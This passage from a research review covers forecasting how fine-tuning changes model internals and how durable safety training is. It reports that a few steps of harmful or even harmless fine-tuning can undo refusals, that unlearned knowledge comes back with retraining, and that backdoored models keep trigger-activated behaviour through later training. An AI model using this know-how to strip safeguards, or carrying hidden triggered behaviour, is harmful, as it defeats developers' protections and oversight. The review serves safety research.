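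One method in the comparison, asking GPT-4o what side effects it would expect, could be used before training. For fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which can weaken a model's safety behaviour, GPT-4o was 94% accurate and the crosscoder 93%. For training on insecure code, GPT-4o was only 28% to 46% accurate, while the crosscoder was 68% to 92% accurate. Forecasts based on a model's internals should be compared with such guesses, because the side effects of some training runs are easy to foresee.

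### Neurons that are almost switched on

Konrad's method looks for parts of the base model that do little now but could easily be put to work. It applies to gated MLPs, the kind in most current language models. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, both computed from the input:

a = φ(g) × u

The function φ acts as a gate. When g is well below zero, φ(g) is close to zero and the neuron is off, whatever the value of u. The table shows three neurons that use SiLU, a common choice of φ. The slope is how fast φ(g) rises as g rises.

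| Neuron | g | Gate output φ(g) | Slope φ′(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 3 | 2.86 | 1.09 |
| Near the boundary | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Off | −5 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The neuron near the boundary contributes nothing, but raising g to 0.5 would open its gate to 0.31. The same increase would barely affect the neuron that is off. Konrad calls it the redirect pathway when fine-tuning recruits active neurons, and the latent pathway when it recruits silent neurons near the boundary.

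Ranking neurons only by how active they are puts latent ones near the bottom, so Konrad's Input Sensitivity Score combines the gate's output with its slope. The forecast is the 50 neurons with the highest product of this score and the size of the gradient on a small set of examples.

In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, 41 of the 50 predicted neurons were among those that fine-tuning had recruited. The best method based on activity alone correctly identified 36, and a plain ranking by activity identified 28. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three methods identified 25, 18 and 14, in the same order.

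The target in Gemma was a pool of 398 neurons out of 9,216, so a random list of 50 would contain about 2.2 of them. The result is far above chance and beats the best simple method by five to seven neurons. But the pool includes every neuron that any fine-tuning task recruited, so a list of neurons that nearly every run changes would score well without distinguishing one run from another. Even a perfect list of 50 would contain only about an eighth of the pool.

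Both results come from a single layer of a fairly small model, and the number of hits fell from 41 in the first to 25 in the second. Konrad would need to test many layers, with a separate target for each task, to show that a developer could rely on the score for a new run.

The recruits are also the neurons whose weights changed most, and these may not be the ones that produce the new behaviour, as Li, Sen and colleagues' results on attention patterns suggest. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, so any forecast that includes the gradient should predict weight changes to some extent. Comparing this forecast with one that uses only the gradient would show how much the gate's slope improves the prediction.

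One might treat redirected neurons as reuse and latent ones as replacement, and some theory supports the second interpretation. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a simple network can learn a feature absent from pretraining by developing units that start near zero, while keeping the features it already has. This requires the output weights to adapt much faster than the hidden ones.

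But a silent neuron can also join an old circuit and do the same job as its neighbours, as the extra heads did in the entity-tracking study, and an active neuron may take on a job unrelated to its old one. The share of recruits that were silent is available before training and could still be a useful predictor of replacement. Konrad's counts combine silent and active recruits, so they do not test this.

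### How close these methods come to a validated forecast

The methods forecast different things, so their hit rates do not show which is best.

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Konrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A pilot on 1% of the data | Two solved examples and an SAE | A small set of examples |
| What the forecast names | 50 components with the largest effects | 100 features that shift most | 50 neurons that training recruits |
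| Hits | 14 to 18 | 57 to 62 | 41 and 25 |
| Hits by chance | About 1 | Under 1 | About 2 (first model) |
| Hits by a simple method | 9 to 12 | Not reported for a comparable list | 36 and 18 |

Chen and colleagues come closest to forecasting a mechanism because they predict each component's effect on the answer, but their method also has the clearest problem with held-out tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on three kinds of training data without fitting a model to the fine-tuned results, but they measured shifts in features, not what the features do. Of the three methods, only Konrad's distinguishes existing activity from unused capacity, but its test was the narrowest.

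None of these methods forecasts reuse, so none has been compared with always predicting it. Even a perfect list of the components that matter after training would not show whether fine-tuning had reused the mechanism. On the task of naming the recipient, only 20% of the fine-tuned Mistral's top components were also in the base model's top 50. Yet in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuning a different model on the same task strengthened the existing circuit. The low overlap could mean that the two models behave differently, or that the top 50 can change a great deal while the computation stays the same.

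Chen and colleagues' method could be adapted to forecast reuse because it estimates an effect for every component. In the invented example, head A produces 0.40 of a total effect of 0.42 in the base model, or 95%. The forecast after training is 0.45 of 1.07, or 42%. A researcher could record this forecast for the old circuit's share, run the full training, and then measure the share with activation patching. If the share were still near 95%, the forecast would be wrong, though a list of components might not reveal the error. If it were near 42%, the researcher would still have to find out whether head B was doing something new or contributing to what head A already did.

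## What a forecast could say about the durability of safety training

Durability is how much later training or other pressure a trained behaviour withstands before it disappears. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its own documents needs the model's refusals to survive. Based on their experiments with models that count letters, Jain and colleagues warned that if safety training adds only a wrapper, a developer could accidentally remove it by fine-tuning the model on a seemingly unrelated task.

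A forecast made before safety training would support the same warning if this argument held:

1. A diagnostic forecasts that safety training will reuse the model's existing mechanisms.
2. The unwanted capability will therefore stay in place.
3. Later training will therefore be able to bring it back cheaply.
4. The safety training will therefore be shallow.

Each step fits some published experiments, but none follows automatically from the one before.

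### Does reuse leave the capability in place?

At least two mechanisms matter in safety training. One produces the unwanted behaviour, such as insults or dangerous instructions, and the other makes the model refuse. Training could leave the unwanted capability untouched whether it builds a new refusal mechanism or strengthens an old refusal feature, so a forecast about refusal alone is not enough to judge how durable the training will be.

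Preference training can reduce an unwanted behaviour while leaving the mechanism behind it almost intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made GPT-2 medium less toxic using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They first identified MLP weights that push the model towards insults and obscenities when active. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic weights barely changed. Small changes throughout the model had shifted its activations so that they triggered these weights less. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating the weights.

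Quieting the most toxic neurons is a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each base model, they patched only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting their activations to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in the others. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, nearly half of which pushed the model towards toxicity. Patching all the neurons that pushed it away from toxicity reproduced about 85% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and more than the whole effect in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

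In all four models, a forecast that DPO would work by quieting the toxic neurons would have missed at least three quarters of the effect, while a forecast that the toxic weights would survive would have been right. The survival of those weights is a reason to expect toxicity to return under further training, but reactivating them by hand does not show how much training that would take.

### Does a surviving capability come back cheaply?

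Research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, comes closer to measuring that cost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, treated as random, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

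where I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody could work out from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that give little help in guessing one another, so any large recovery on the test facts had to come from information still in the weights. When the facts came from pretraining and the unlearning did little damage elsewhere, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would score 25%, which is 42% of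 the original's accuracy. In that example, after correcting for guesses, a result of 88% would mean that about four fifths of the knowledge had come back.

Unlearning seemed to work better on invented birthdays learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so testing forecasts on models with planted mechanisms could mislead. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also found signs of suppression when it recovered unlearned knowledge with steering vectors computed only from English questions, though the effect varied between languages.

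If surviving knowledge lets a model recover a capability with little training, a model that never learned the material should need more. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on such material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

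The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts. Filtering removed knowledge but left the general ability to read a passage and use it, so whether "the capability" survived depends on whether a developer means the knowledge or the reading ability.

Later work used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to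 train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results at 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

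By this measure, document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. A small model probably needs much less training to match another small model's predictions of medical papers than a larger one needs to answer questions about specific facts. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the 1-billion-parameter model saw in pretraining. A claim that safety training is durable therefore has to specify the later training and what would count as failure.

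The comparison also shows that the amount of training needed for recovery depends on more than whether the model has the knowledge. Both the filtered and the suppressed models had missed most of the medical text, but one needed 20 times as much training as the other. The kind of change matters in ordinary unlearning too. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training easily reverses changes to the dominant components of a model's internal representations, while changes to minor components are more resistant.

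### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Ordinary safety training often changes much less in a model than unlearning tries to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the predictions of chat models and their base models on harmful answers and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. When answers were made to begin with a refusal, the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, answered 330 harmful requests harmfully as little as 2.1% of the time, down from 68.6%. Safety training can therefore achieve a lot by making such openings more likely and relying on the base model's existing tendency to continue them safely. The argument from reuse to shallowness seems to hold in this case. After six steps of training on harmful examples, the chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to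 87.9%.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it complied with none of their harmful test requests. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often it complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Later fine-tuning | After 256 extra safety examples | After about 10,000 |
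|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, all weights | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 58.8% | 31.2% |

Within each column the safety-trained model is the same, so the differences come entirely from the later fine-tuning. A forecast made before safety training cannot predict them unless it also specifies that fine-tuning. Besides weakening refusal, full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered these models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 14 to 16 points.

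Guo and colleagues argue that the refusal mechanism survived but lost its influence over the output. Signals favouring refusal grew stronger through the middle and late layers of the damaged model, but signals favouring compliance grew even stronger. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0%. If those examples revived the original mechanism, the argument about hidden capabilities also applies to safety, and later training can suppress refusal without removing it, just as safety training can suppress a harmful capability.

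Some of this evidence has a simpler explanation. Opening the answer with an apology reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model, but Qi and colleagues saw almost the same effect in a base model with no safety training. Refusals may also be quick to learn from scratch. To distinguish revived refusals from newly learned ones, researchers would need a control like the one Jain and colleagues used. In this case, it would be a model that had never learned to refuse. Another test copied the last layer's activation from the intact model into the damaged one and restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the activation at that layer almost determines the next token.

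Safety training can affect more than the opening words of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This helped when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, but it does not show that the safety training would withstand further training.

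### Durable reuse and fragile replacement

Safety training might last longer if it drew more on what the model can already do. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared fixed refusals with answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. They trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after that last stage.

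| Model | Fixed refusals | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

All three models ended up safer when trained on explanations than on fixed refusals, but partly because they had started safer. In Llama, harmful answers rose by 26 points with explanations and 38 with fixed refusals. The two methods led to similar rises in Mistral, and in Qwen the model trained on explanations lost slightly more safety. So whether training on explanations is more durable depends on whether durability means the final level of safety or how much of it was lost.

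The same experiments tested a method that extends safety training deeper into an answer by teaching a model to recover after a harmful opening. In eight of nine comparisons, models trained this way gave more harmful answers after the last stage than models trained without it, though some differences were small. They had often started out less safe, so their safety could still decline less than that of the other models.

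Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they are unnatural for the model. Before any training on the answers, Llama's loss on four harmful prompts was 6.7 for a fixed refusal, 7.1 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 1.2 for natural answers. A developer could measure this loss in advance and might use it to forecast durability. The larger test was less direct, because it measured how improbable the safety-trained model's outputs were under the original model. More improbable outputs went with larger drops in safety, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled the results.

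This evidence is behavioural, and nobody traced the circuits behind the explanations, but it at least counts against treating reuse as a sign of shallowness. Ordinary fine-tuning creates pressure to preserve a feature that many other behaviours depend on, but not a wrapper that only produces an apology, so the shared feature could be harder to remove.

Refusal in finished chat models is an example of the opposite combination. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed from the one in its base model. Yet when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmless examples, its harmful compliance rose from 6% to 75%. A new direction does not prove that the whole mechanism is new, but whatever post-training had changed was not durable.

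A trained behaviour can also survive later training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger) persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The later training may rarely have activated the backdoors, which would protect them whether they used old components or new ones.

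Another theory predicts durability without looking at mechanisms at all. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises it, a model under further training springs back towards the behaviour it learned from its largest dataset:

pull towards dataset i ∝ size of dataset i × change in the model's KL divergence from it

There is far more pretraining data than safety data, so this theory predicts that safety training will usually be fragile, whether it reuses mechanisms or replaces them. The persistent backdoors are hard for the theory to explain. Still, a mechanistic forecast of durability should have to beat a baseline that uses only the amount of data.

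### When replacement is rare

Suppose a developer takes a forecast of replacement as a sign that safety training will last. If replacement is rare, most such forecasts will be wrong even with a fairly accurate diagnostic. Assume that 10% of fine-tuning runs replace the mechanism and that the diagnostic is right 80% of the time in either case. In 1,000 runs:

| | Forecast of replacement | Forecast of reuse | Total |
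|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism replaced | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Mechanism reused | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A forecast of replacement is correct in 80 of 260 cases, or about 31%. A forecast of reuse is correct 97% of the time, compared with 90% for always predicting reuse. For forecasts of replacement to be right half the time, the diagnostic's false alarm rate on reuse runs would have to fall from 20% to about 9%.

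The 10% replacement rate is an assumption, since the comparisons of real models gave no reliable estimate. If 30% of runs replaced the mechanism, a forecast of replacement would be right 63% of the time. A developer would therefore need to know how often similar runs replace the mechanism before deciding how much to rely on a forecast.

The developer also wants to know whether safety will be durable, which has to be inferred from the forecast mechanism. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of replaced mechanisms and a tenth of reused ones lead to durable safety. Without a forecast, the chance of durable safety is 14%. A forecast of replacement raises it to 22%, and a forecast of reuse lowers it to 11%. An 80% accurate diagnostic can therefore lose much of its value when mechanism and durability are only loosely related.

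### Forecasting before a run or testing after it

Forecasting is most useful when a mistake is hard to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, but a developer has to filter before pretraining. A developer who relies on unlearning and later finds that it doesn't last can switch to filtering only by pretraining again. An early warning that later safeguards would leave the capability intact could help the developer avoid a second pretraining run.

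However, nearly all the diagnostics in the earlier sections need a base model, which doesn't exist when a developer is choosing the pretraining data. A developer could run them on a smaller or older model, but the results might not carry over. They are better suited to choosing between kinds of safety data before a long post-training run. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their measure of how surprising the answers are in this way, for screening and not as a substitute for testing safety directly.

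Direct tests of durability often need little data or compute. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions, and Guo and colleagues' smallest runs used 100 examples. Even O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A developer can run these tests without first establishing what happened to a mechanism. When the safety training is also short, the developer can train one model with each of two methods and test both, so a forecast would save little.

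Passing a test shows only that a model withstood the training that the testers tried. Short tests can be especially misleading. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which fine-tuning on an unrelated task can first move the weights in directions that don't affect safety, then curve into directions that do. Under the theory's conditions, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in the run, so doubling the length could multiply the damage by 16. A forecast based only on the first gradients would miss this too. Knowing the mechanism might help testers decide which kinds of training to try and for how long.

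Some methods inspect the finished model without attacking it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the location of weight changes to predict how well an unlearned model will resist retraining. It checks whether the changes fall mainly on weights that matter for the unwanted knowledge and avoid those needed for everything else. This could save some testing, but it requires the unlearned model, so it can't help anyone choose an unlearning method before training.

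Direct tests of a finished model are better evidence about it than a forecast made before training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, a developer could use a forecast to explain why it chose a method or a set of tests, but not to show that the resulting safeguards last.

The developer statements that O'Brien and colleagues quote do not rely on a forecast of how fine-tuning will change a mechanism. In these three passages from 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each described dangerous capabilities that their models had, might have or might soon reach. Three passages are too few to establish what developers rely on elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues also found that several developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the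 result. Outsiders therefore could not judge how durable those safeguards were, even though filtering had outlasted the post-training methods in direct tests.
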